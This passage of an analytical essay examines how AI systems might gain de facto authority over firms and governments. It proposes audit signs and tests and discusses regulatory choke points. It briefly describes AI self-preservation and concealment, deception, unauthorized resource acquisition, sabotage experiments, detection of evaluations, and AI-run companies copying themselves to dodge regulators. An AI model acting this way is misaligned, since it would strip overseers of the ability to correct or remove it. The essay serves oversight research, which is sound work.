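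One objection is that a human with legal title to power has every reason to use it personally, so most such arrangements would be ordinary dictatorships equipped with advanced AI. A system that ran the security service might detect a plan to switch it off before anyone could act, but this answer assumes that the system is trying to stay in power and can hide that well. It is much more plausible that a leader would use AI to escape human checks than that the AI would then take real control from the leader. Foreign governments could treat the resulting regime like a puppet state, but only if they found out that the AI was making the decisions.

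### Trading companies that became governments

The Dutch and English East India Companies are the best-known cases of businesses that came to rule. In 1602 the Dutch parliament, the States General, granted the Dutch company a charter that gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also allowed the company to make treaties with local rulers in the States General's name, build forts, and appoint governors, soldiers and judicial officers. In 1619 the company conquered the town of Jayakarta on Java and renamed it Batavia. It then set up courts there and collected taxes, including a monthly poll tax on Chinese residents.

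The English company received its charter from Elizabeth I on the last day of 1600. At first it had little more than a trade monopoly and the right to make rules for its own people. A new charter in 1661 let its governors and councils judge everyone who lived under the company in its settlements. The charter also let the company make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

The company's largest gain came in Bengal, then a rich province of the weakening Mughal Empire. In 1757 its army defeated the nawab, the provincial ruler, at Plassey, and the company replaced him with a friendlier one. In 1764 it defeated an alliance of the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, the ruler of neighboring Awadh and a later nawab of Bengal. In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue and administer civil justice in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return, the company promised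 him 2.6 million rupees a year.

Little changed for taxpayers at first. The nawab kept his title and, formally, his power over criminal justice. For about seven years, until 1772, the foreign company received the revenue of a vast province but left tax collection to Indian officials taxpayers already knew, under an experienced administrator, Muhammad Reza Khan.

This history is a poor precedent for gaining authority without a formal grant. Both companies had armies and charters from their home governments, and the *diwani* was a grant from the ruler whose right to give it was hardest to dispute. An AI-controlled company has no soldiers and no charter to govern, and a modern state would be unlikely to give it control of taxes and courts in a single document.

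But a state could grant such powers piece by piece. It might let an AI-controlled company run a port, then inspect the cargo, then assess the customs duties, and finally hear the first appeal against them. Each contract would look like ordinary outsourcing. Hume observed that a wealthy class with even a small share of public power can gradually extend it. The company would still depend on the government, which could cancel the contracts, much as the British Crown took India over from the East India Company in 1858.

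When President Milei likened Argentina's proposed non-human corporations to the Dutch company, Harari objected to the lack of an accountable human. The English company's record supports part of that objection. It had named directors and shareholders, yet it went on collecting revenue during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed millions, and Parliament did not seriously regulate it until 1773. Accountable humans were not enough to prevent the harm, but Parliament could question and impeach them, which it could not have done with a company run by software. A committee of the House of Commons examined Robert Clive, who had won at Plassey, and the Commons later impeached Warren Hastings, the company's governor-general.

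The comparison is weaker as a forecast because it leaves out the charters and the armies. Another of Harari's warnings, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), seems closer to what AI could do without either. His biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Officials who did not understand their own ministries would have little choice but to sign what the AI system gave them.

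### Handing over power on purpose

People might also openly choose to let an AI system make certain decisions because it makes better ones than they do. In his theory of authority, Raz argues similarly that a direction can be legitimately binding if people would more reliably do what they have good reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. An AI system that allocated hospital beds better than any doctor might seem to meet this condition.

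In November 2026, a report by the news outlet Axios set off a public argument about this possibility among the heads of the leading AI companies. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some employees at the AI company Anthropic believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. Mills's sources compared this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

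Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

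Rival executives spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea."

Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Axios stood by its story, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to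 ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

A month earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a third attitude in a Harvard lecture. He said that many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governing bodies and companies because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball urged the audience to reject that view. In November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that it did not necessarily represent OpenAI's position.

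None of these executives publicly supports letting AI govern. The evidence for that view is a report of what unnamed employees think and some remarks by Amodei about particular fields. All the companies also have a commercial interest in sounding responsible, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

Amodei's reply distinguishes an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but some cases fall between the two. A self-driving car goes where its passenger asks, while a system that distributes a country's income decides what millions of people will get, whether or not they asked it to. The hospital system does some of both, since it completes a task for the hospital and also gives patients a decision they may have to live with. A society could hand over many such tasks, and with them some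 of the power to govern, without ever voting to do so.

Being better at making decisions also does not give anyone the right to make them. A retired judge may know the law better than the judge on the bench, but nobody has to obey the retired one. A legislature could answer this objection by passing a law that gave the AI system its powers and let voters take them back. But that would be a formal grant of authority, and courts might still strike it down. Judges who followed the reasoning in the Diella case would probably want at least a clear legal basis, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

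### Do people follow orders from an AI?

Most experiments in this area test whether people take an AI system's advice. They show that AI can be persuasive, which is different from having authority. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues gave about 1,200 people a quiz while a human or an AI model tried to talk them into particular answers. People chose the answer the AI model promoted about 68% of the time, against 60% for human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers changed their minds about what was true, but they had no duty to agree.

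Advice can change what people do as well as what they believe. In a study by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024), *Corrupted Algorithms?*, participants read advice before reporting a private die roll, and their pay depended on the number they reported. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, and the effect was the same whether a person or an AI system had written it. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system did not change the effect.

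People may follow a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They probably thought the robot knew the way out, so their behavior, too, is closer to trusting advice than to obeying.

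Fewer studies test whether people obey a machine's orders. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier and colleagues (2013) gave 27 people the tedious job of renaming computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When participants tried to stop, either a human experimenter or a small talking robot told them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people with the human carried on to the end (86%), compared with 6 of the 13 with the robot (46%). The sample is tiny and the robot looked like a toy, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even so, nearly half the people in the robot's group kept doing a task they wanted to stop because a machine told them to.

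*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports similar results from a larger set of four studies, with 1,701 participants in total. People were consistently less willing to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in a study with real money at stake. This seemed to be partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI supervisor.

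These results suggest that people accept AI advice about as readily as human advice, or more so, but resist AI commands more than human ones. An AI-controlled organization would therefore have a practical reason to send its orders through a human manager. However, the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and no participant risked losing a job or a license by refusing. The two studies of orders also predate the most capable AI agents. Employees at the AI-managed shop in San Francisco work for an AI system under ordinary employment terms, so their behavior may be a better guide to daily obedience than laboratory experiments.

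### Which routes need the least new recognition?

| Route, from least new recognition to most | What the AI system could use already | What others would still have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| An official stops overruling it | The office's legal powers and the public's habit of obeying | Nothing new |
| A recognized human fronts for it | The human's position | Nothing new, unless the human took power in a coup |
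| Nobody can replace its service | Ordinary company status | Customers must come to treat its terms as orders |
| People hand over power on purpose | The offices it would take over | An open legal grant, and probably a public that accepts it |
| A company becomes a ruler | Ordinary company status | Grants of public powers, obedience from residents and dealings with other governments |

The order of the first two could change with the circumstances. A front has to agree to the arrangement and keep it secret, while an official only has to stop reading what they approve. A deliberate handover ranks above a company gaining power because a single legislature could complete it, and foreign governments would still be dealing with the same state. The East India Companies, by contrast, needed charters at home, military victories and the acceptance of rulers across Asia.

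The ranking does not measure how likely each route is. A country might openly hand a narrow power to an AI system long before any official loses control of a ministry. But the routes that need the least recognition also leave opponents the least to challenge. Albania's opposition could take two presidential decrees to court, but a procurement officer can sign 200 awards every Friday without any decree for opponents to contest.

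## What signs would show that authority is passing to an AI?

If authority passed to an AI system without any formal act, outsiders would have to infer the change from how people behave. Courts and foreign ministries have long judged unrecognized rulers this way, and their practice suggests eight signs that authority is passing to an AI in an organization it controls. The list relies on an analogy between such rulers and AI, and nobody has tested it.

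### Eight signs from the practice of recognition

Obedience comes first because Taft's ruling on Tinoco depended on it. The signs about correspondence and standing arrangements come from the case of the Taliban, whose foreign partners chose whom to send their ambassadors to and later set up joint bodies. Records are on the list because the International Court of Justice made an exception for births and marriages that South Africa had registered in Namibia, and disputes are there because the East India Company gained control of civil justice in Bengal.

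In the puppet-state cases, the test is whether the people in office make the decisions. Control must have some prospect of lasting to count as effective, and an organization's control would have that if nobody could do without the organization. Two companies wanted Tinoco's acts upheld after he lost power because they stood to lose money otherwise.

| Sign | What to measure | Who holds the data | Innocent explanation |
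|---|---|---|---|
| Human refusals become rare or have no effect | How many recommendations people refuse, and how many refusals take effect | The organization | The advice is good |
| Outsiders address the AI system instead of the officeholder | How many requests and appeals go to each | The organization and its correspondents | The system answers faster |
| Occasional contacts become standing arrangements | Open-ended contracts, joint committees and permanent data links | Counterparties and regulators | Regular business needs a routine |
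| Others accept its records as proof | Cases in which a court, bank or insurer asks for no other evidence | Courts, banks and insurers | The records are accurate |
| It settles disputes between others | How many disputes it decides, and how many losers comply without having agreed to its role | The parties and the courts | Both sides chose it as a cheap arbitrator |
| A new human signatory makes no difference | Decisions on similar cases before and after the change | The organization | Clear rules leave little discretion |
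| Replacing the AI would take longer than the organization could survive without it | Days needed to replace it, and days the organization could last | The organization, its suppliers and its insurers | Any specialized supplier is slow to replace |
| Outsiders protect it | Lobbying, lawsuits and spending against its removal | Lobbying registers and courts | They are protecting their own contracts |

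Apparent signs that authority is passing to an AI system often have an innocent explanation, which observers need a way to check. For example, decisions may stay the same under a new signatory because the rules are clear. To test this, an auditor could give 100 difficult cases to two officials who decide separately, without seeing the system's recommendations. If they disagree on 20 cases, the rules leave real discretion, so clear rules cannot explain why every signatory reaches the same answer as the system.

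Some people already defer to AI in some private decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority figure and some who appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for this kind of disempowerment rose over time in the study's user feedback data, but the cause is uncertain. These conversations are only weak evidence about institutions, because someone who asks an assistant how to end a relationship is not bypassing an officeholder.

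### Why refusal is the most informative test

Only a disagreement between a manager and an AI system shows whose decision counts. If both choose the same crane for a port, the port buys it whichever of them is in charge.

A low refusal rate alone is weak evidence that authority is passing to an AI, because people also seldom refuse good advice. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for AI agents' permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions by the company's own staff in the work of its programming agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the staff may have had less to correct.

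Among Claude Code users, newcomers let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with long experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, saying the same figures show that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." The figures don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users missed.

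To measure how much control officials still have over an AI system's recommendations, an auditor has to know the right answers in advance. Imagine three offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations a month from an AI system and refuse ten of them. The auditor plants 50 more recommendations, each with a serious error that a competent official should catch. A senior official also refuses 20 sound recommendations without explaining why, to see whether the refusals take effect.

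| Office | Ordinary refusal rate | Planted errors caught | Trial refusals that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 45 of 50 | 20 of 20 |
| B | 1% | 1 of 50 | 20 of 20 |
| C | 1% | 45 of 50 | 4 of 20 |

Office A gets good advice and checks it properly. If nine of its ten ordinary refusals concerned real errors, and its staff catch 90% of errors, the system probably made about ten errors that month and the staff missed one. In office B, people sign without reading, so the system could have made ten errors or several hundred with the same refusal rate.

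Authority has passed to the AI system most clearly in Office C, where people treat its direction as binding even when the officeholder has refused it. Staff there notice errors but cannot stop them, perhaps because colleagues further down the line act on the system's recommendation whatever the official says. Office B's officials could still stop the system, but they no longer know when to do so.

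A small number of trials can miss a problem. If a share *p* of all cases would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of cases would fail, and that 90 are needed if only 5% would fail. The same formula applies to trial refusals. An office that ignored one refusal in 20 would have about a 60% chance of passing a test of ten.

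The test also has practical limits. Auditors must be able to stop a planted error before it harms anyone. Airport X-ray machines avoid this danger by adding fake images of weapons to scans of real bags. Auditors should also choose trial refusals that are easy to reverse. Staff who know that a test is under way may look harder than usual. An AI system that handles the planted files might also identify them, since advanced models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.

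### Current proposals and data

Most current measurements of human control concern AI companies, which are automating their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this automation. The metric most similar to a planted-error test is an experiment in which researchers tell an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, then count how many attempts the company's oversight catches.

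Chan and colleagues also propose surveying staff about each major decision, asking, among other things, whether they adopted the AI's recommendation without significant modification. They warn that researchers might understate the AI's role to protect their own reputations. They also suggest listing every action that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval, a measure that a bank or ministry could easily adapt.

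Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit to test whether people understand the work they approve. The people responsible for a piece of research would answer questions about it without help from AI. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could show they understand it.

In one fictional example, a team's members had reviewed every change to a tool that ranked AI models. The team's leader explained the design well but said that the tool excluded unfinished test runs. In fact it gave those runs partial scores, so an unfinished run could outrank a completed one. The team's approval records had shown no sign of a problem. A fictional example is evidence only that such a failure is possible, but this one shows why an auditor should ask follow-up questions instead of counting approvals.

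In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a human supervised, corrected and approved the results. They object that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. The 26% figure therefore does not measure how often a human could have refused for sound reasons.

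Outsiders may not get to see the most useful evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, the evaluator, considered most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. A port or bank could give a similar reason for withholding its refusal logs. Regulators would then have to rely more on evidence from courts, insurers and customers.

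Shariff's proposed score for the gap between documented and practised authority would apply to any kind of organization. Investigators would sample past decisions and compare the official decision-maker with whoever actually decided. They would also use meeting and email records to map whom people consult, and interview staff about influence that leaves no written trace. The method could show fairly directly when a human is the decision-maker in name only, but collecting employees' messages raises serious privacy problems.

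Other proposals focus on dangers in the AI model itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers disagree about what losing control means, and describes a list of seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. A model could show none of the seven and still gain authority because the people around it had stopped checking its work.

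### A port company at the start and three years later

In an invented example, a port authority hires an AI-controlled company to clear cargo. The company's AI system checks each container's papers and recommends whether to release the container. Customs officers can reject its recommendations, and the company's human director signs the daily release list.

At first, 12 officers check 600 recommendations a day, which gives them 9.6 minutes for each one in an eight-hour shift. Over three years, the number of daily recommendations triples, and nine officers retire and are not replaced. The remaining three have 48 seconds for each recommendation.

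In the table, a sign scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is present but an innocent explanation fits equally well, and 2 if there is evidence against the innocent explanation.

| Sign | At the start | Score | Three years later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Officers refuse 4% of recommendations and catch 46 of 50 planted errors. All 20 trial refusals take effect | 0 | Officers refuse 0.3% and catch 6 of 50. Gate staff release the cargo anyway after 9 of 20 trial refusals | 2 |
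| Correspondence | Importers send 10% of their queries to the system | 0 | They send it 92%, and it answers within seconds | 1 |
| Standing arrangements | The company has a one-year contract and a permanent link to customs computers | 1 | The contract renews automatically, and shipping lines join weekly meetings | 1 |
| Records | Insurers ask for an officer's inspection report | 0 | Insurers rely on the system's log, even in three cases where an inspection contradicted it | 2 |
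| Disputes | Shippers and truckers take their disputes to court | 0 | The system decides 400 disputes a year. In 60, the loser had never agreed to its role but complied | 2 |
| Signatory | A stand-in director decides 15 of 100 difficult cases differently | 0 | Three directors in a row sign every recommendation on such cases | 2 |
| Replacement | Officers could take over in 2 days, and the port can store 5 days of cargo | 0 | Taking over would need 40 days, and with triple the traffic the port can store less than 2 days of cargo | 1 |
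| Protection | Nobody objects when the port considers rival bids | 0 | Shipping lines lobby the minister against rival bids | 1 |

The total rises from 1 to 12 out of a possible 16, but adding the scores exaggerates the change because several signs share a cause. The loss of nine officers explains both the missed errors and much of the delay in replacing the system. Rost (2026) similarly argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, under a future superintelligent authority, checks that normally work independently could fail together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it.

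The behavior of the gate staff, insurers and truckers matters more than the total. The gate staff follow the system even after an officer has refused, the insurers trust its log over an inspection, and the truckers accept its rulings though they never agreed to. So the company has gained authority over clearing cargo and over some disputes at this port. The table contains no evidence that anyone would obey the company on other matters.

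The port authority can still legally end the contract, but if it did so overnight, it would run out of storage in less than two days and then wait about 38 more days for a replacement. Someone who saw only the ordinary records would find few refusals, fast answers and satisfied shipping lines, and might reasonably conclude that the port had hired an excellent contractor.

### Payment networks would show many of the same signs

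Societies already depend on systems that few people call authorities. A card network such as Visa would show at least five of the eight signs on this list. It has standing contracts with banks, its transaction records help settle arguments about who paid, and its rules decide many disputes between shoppers and shops. Replacing it would take much longer than most shops could survive without card payments, and banks would probably defend it.

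Card networks have some authority, as their security rules for shops show, so a list of signs that identified it would be working correctly.

But those five signs don't show that an AI system is in charge. The refusal and signatory signs matter most for that. A card network's managers can reject its software's recommendations, and a new chief executive can change its policy. Outsiders can overrule the managers too, as the European Union did when it capped the fees that banks charge each other on many card payments, although its legislators could not have run a card network.

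Rost argues that delegating power to bodies such as central banks works because the people who delegate it can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly observes that people who delegate to AI may still have the effective right to make decisions, ways to replace the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, people can depend heavily on a payment network and still control it. The network would be a greater concern if its managers signed whatever an AI system proposed and regulators could no longer put a new rule into effect.

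### Would the signs appear too late?

Formal recognition tends to come after authority has shifted. Governments dealt with the Taliban for years before Russia recognized it as Afghanistan's government, and a court might accept an AI system's records only after banks have relied on them for a decade. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

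There is good reason not to wait for lawsuits, lobbying or new laws, because the earliest warnings would probably come from inside the organization. Staff might spend less time on each file, catch fewer planted errors and estimate that replacing the system would take longer. At the port, an auditor could have seen that staff were spending less time on each container well before any shipping line wrote to the minister.

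Early measurements also provide a baseline, which is needed because using AI can weaken the skills required to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this effect as "oversight degrades the overseer." If officials first test themselves after several years of using AI, they may compare the AI system with people who have already lost much of their ability.

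*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a mathematical model that subtracts what a person can expect to achieve with an AI adviser from what they could originally have achieved without one, judged by their original goals. By analogy, suppose officials working alone once decided 90 of 100 cases correctly, but three years later they decide 60 correctly alone and 88 with the system. The system adds 28 correct decisions to what the officials can now manage alone, but the office still gets two fewer right than it originally did.

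How often to repeat the tests depends on how fast people lose the ability to take over, which is very uncertain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, so half would be gone in just over eight years. But one study it cites measured skill losses of 10% to 15% a month among people who relied on AI. At 10% a month, half the skill would be gone in under seven months, so an annual test would come too late.

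Auditors also need the organization's cooperation for early testing. A director knowingly fronting for an AI system could refuse to let them plant errors or see the logs. A refusal would justify closer attention but would not prove that the system was in charge, since an honest company might also refuse in order to protect its customers' data.

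## Where could recognition be withheld, and would withholding it work?

If an auditor finds that an AI system has taken charge of a port company, someone still has to refuse the company something it needs, such as a bank account or a license. A choke point is a required step toward acceptance where a few gatekeepers can refuse an organization.

Whether a refusal stops an organization depends largely on how many other institutions could accept it instead. Suppose an organization needs one bank account, 500 banks could open it, and each has a 99% chance of refusing. If the banks decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the organization will almost certainly find a bank. If it needs a license that only one regulator issues, and that regulator is 99% likely to refuse, the organization is 99% likely to be stopped. In practice, banks don't decide independently,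 because they follow the same laws and buy similar screening software, so a single rule could lead nearly all of them to refuse.

The table lists the gatekeepers in roughly the order an organization would meet them. The last column is a judgment, since nobody appears to have measured it.

| Gatekeeper | What it usually checks now | What an AI-controlled organization might lack | How many would have to refuse |
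|---|---|---|---|
| Company registry | The company's name and address, and in some countries its directors' identities | A human director | Nearly all registries, since a company can trade abroad |
| Bank | Who owns or controls the customer | A beneficial owner | Nearly all banks that serve its market |
| Insurer | How likely a claim is and how much it could cost | A record of past claims | All that offer a type of cover the law requires |
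| Licensing body | Whether a qualified person is in charge | That person | Often one, but only for the licensed activity |
| Data center | Whether the customer can pay | Usually nothing | Nearly all, if the AI system can move |
| Court | Whether the company exists and who may act for it | Validly appointed officers | One, for property within its reach |
| Government | Whether the organization obeys the law | A person to hold responsible | One to dissolve a company, nearly all to isolate a state |

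### Company registries

A founder who forms a limited liability company in Delaware has to give the state little more than the company's name and the address of an agent who can receive legal papers. Britain is stricter. Every British company needs at least one human director, and new directors have had to verify their identities since November 2025.

An AI system with no human helper would fail the British check, but one with a human serving as director in name only would pass, because the registry confirms that the director is a real person without checking whether that person decides anything. A refusal would also have limited effect, since courts generally recognize companies validly formed in another jurisdiction.

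### Banks and the missing beneficial owner

Banks have to find out more than registries do. Laws against money laundering require them to identify a customer's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, which countries write into their own laws. FATF revised its rule on companies in 2022 and last amended its Recommendations in June 2026 (FATF 2012). According to FSRC, the financial regulator of Saint Kitts and Nevis, countries must have enough information to identify the people in control and how they exercise it.

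The European Union has adopted a regulation with two tests for beneficial owners. A person qualifies if they hold at least 25% of a company's shares, votes or other ownership interest, or if they can impose relevant decisions on it in some other way. Companies and banks must apply both tests, even if the first has already identified an owner. The regulation takes effect on July 10, 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*.

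Both tests are meant to identify a human being, and there might not be one. Andres Knobel's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* describes four ways people might use AI to set up or run companies. In two, a human stays in control and uses AI to invent identities or automate registrations, which resembles existing abuses of nominees and ready-made companies. In the third, a person registers a company but leaves control entirely to AI. In the fourth, an AI system both registers and controls the company.

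Knobel, who researches beneficial ownership for the Tax Justice Network, an advocacy group, finds the gap where an AI makes its own decisions. Someone who programs a company to buy gold below a fixed price still controls it through those instructions. A founder with no technical background who pays for an AI service that makes its own decisions has no such influence, but could still be legally registered as the owner. If someone only asks an openly available AI model to make money, and the model decides to form companies, that person may own no part of them.

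The EU regulation does not forbid companies with no identifiable owner, but it requires them to state that they have no beneficial owner or could not determine one, explain why, and give the details of their senior managers. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) notes that those managers do not count as beneficial owners. The company's bank must record that it found no owner and normally verify the managers' identities. The bank may investigate further or turn the company away, but a company that truthfully reported AI control could still get an account.

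The regulation's definition of a formal nominee has a similar gap. A formal nominee acts on instructions from a natural person or a legal entity, and an AI system is neither. A director who carried out an AI system's instructions would therefore not be a formal nominee, although banks may also look for less formal arrangements.

Knobel proposes that the law also treat people who benefit from a company, especially financially, as beneficial owners. Colombia already does this for people with the right to receive dividends. Knobel's proposal would probably identify someone behind most AI-run companies today, because people set them up to make money. It would miss a company that spent all its profits on more computing power. It would also need a limit, since employees and suppliers benefit from a company too.

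*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an organization would stay dormant unless its chain of control ended in a natural person or an accountable fiduciary. An AI system able to set its own goals would also need live human control, or a live way for people to recover control, before it could act. Under the EU regulation, by contrast, a company can report that nobody owns it and keep operating.

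The United States has moved the other way. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that American companies are permanently exempt from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government. The Treasury will also delete what Americans have already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury presented the change as relief for millions of law-abiding small businesses. It does reduce their paperwork, but it also leaves no federal list on which an ownerless American company would stand out.

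The change did not itself repeal a separate 2016 rule under which American banks ask company customers to name their large owners and one person with significant responsibility for running the business. That person could hold the role in name only, in which case the main check on AI control of an American company would be how carefully its bank asked questions.

### Insurers, licensing bodies and data centers

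Unlike registries, insurers lose money if they misjudge a company, so they have a reason to check it. An insurer could require a company to name someone able to stop its AI system, and then test whether that person can do it. British employers must insure against injuries to their staff, so a company that no insurer would cover could not lawfully employ people there. But insurers price risk and have no reason to care who ought to be in charge. If AI-run firms had fewer accidents than their rivals, insurers would probably offer them discounts.

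Licensing bodies often require a qualified human, such as the pharmacist responsible for a pharmacy or the master of a ship. Refusing a license can work immediately because the applicant usually can't get one elsewhere. But a refusal blocks only the licensed activity, and the required human might follow the AI system's instructions in everything.

A data center could stop the AI system itself instead of one of its accounts. No general rule appears to require data centers to find out whether a human controls a customer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a British bill that would bring data centers under cybersecurity rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules concern attacks on essential services, not who gives orders inside a customer's company. A system that could run on ordinary rented hardware might move elsewhere,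 so hosts in many countries would have to refuse it.

### Courts and California's AB 316

Courts rarely need to ask who makes a company's decisions, but some company law would let them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that a company's legal responsibilities ultimately lead back to identifiable humans. It cites Australian law, which treats as an officer anyone who takes part in a company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. If a person was really in charge, an Australian judge could therefore look past a nominal director to that person.

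Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim for harm by arguing that the system acted on its own. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. The law also does not help them collect from a company that has no assets. Its main value against an AI-run company is that victims could also sue the developer, who is more likely to be able to pay.

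A single court can matter a great deal if it has power over the asset. Venezuela's gold stayed in London for years while its government could spend money freely in Caracas. An AI-controlled company with its savings in one bank would be similarly exposed. If it spread them over 20 countries, 20 courts would have to act against it.

### Hoel and Aguirre's "machine corporations"

The most detailed recent case for refusing AI-run companies is *The Rights Monster*, a paper published on December 2, 2026, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) explains that companies have acquired many of a person's rights over several hundred years, and that an AI system running a company would inherit all of them, including the ability to spend money on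 American elections. He expects some AI systems to use any rights they get to press for more.

Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that Hoel and Aguirre call companies run by AI machine corporations, or M-corps. The worst an M-corp could face is a fine or dissolution, so it could break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. For example, if a fraud would earn $1 million and carried a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine would be $500,000 and the fraud would be profitable. The manager of a human-run company would weigh the same profit and fine, but might also go to prison. This difference is smaller in practice, since executives rarely go to prison for what their companies do.

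In the paper's main scenario, thousands of M-corps do business in Europe or the United States but register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organizations that run on software and members' votes. When regulators pursue one company, the others go to court, take over its assets and set up replacements. Dissolving a company is a serious threat to people who spent ten years building it, but much less of a threat to an AI system that can form another one the same afternoon.

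Hoel and Aguirre propose that a company be allowed to form or do business in a jurisdiction only if an identifiable person really controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national register that would link each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. Prosecutors often have to prove what a company intended, and in an M-corp the evidence could lie in millions of pages of machine reasoning. Hoel and Aguirre would therefore ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and put more of the liability for harm on developers whose agents are opaque. They suggest that FATF could update its standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

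A banking rule would probably work better than any single registry's refusal, because nearly all large companies need banks and FATF's standards already influence bank regulation worldwide. But it would work only if banks could tell whether the person who signs for a company actually controls it. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from selling their services as the accountable human, or how far a jurisdiction may restrict companies formed elsewhere.

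Such rules might be popular. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Mark Brakel (2026) cites a June 2026 American poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel wrote for Aguirre's institute. The poll question also did not cover ordinary companies that use AI managers.

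### Capital rules and registers

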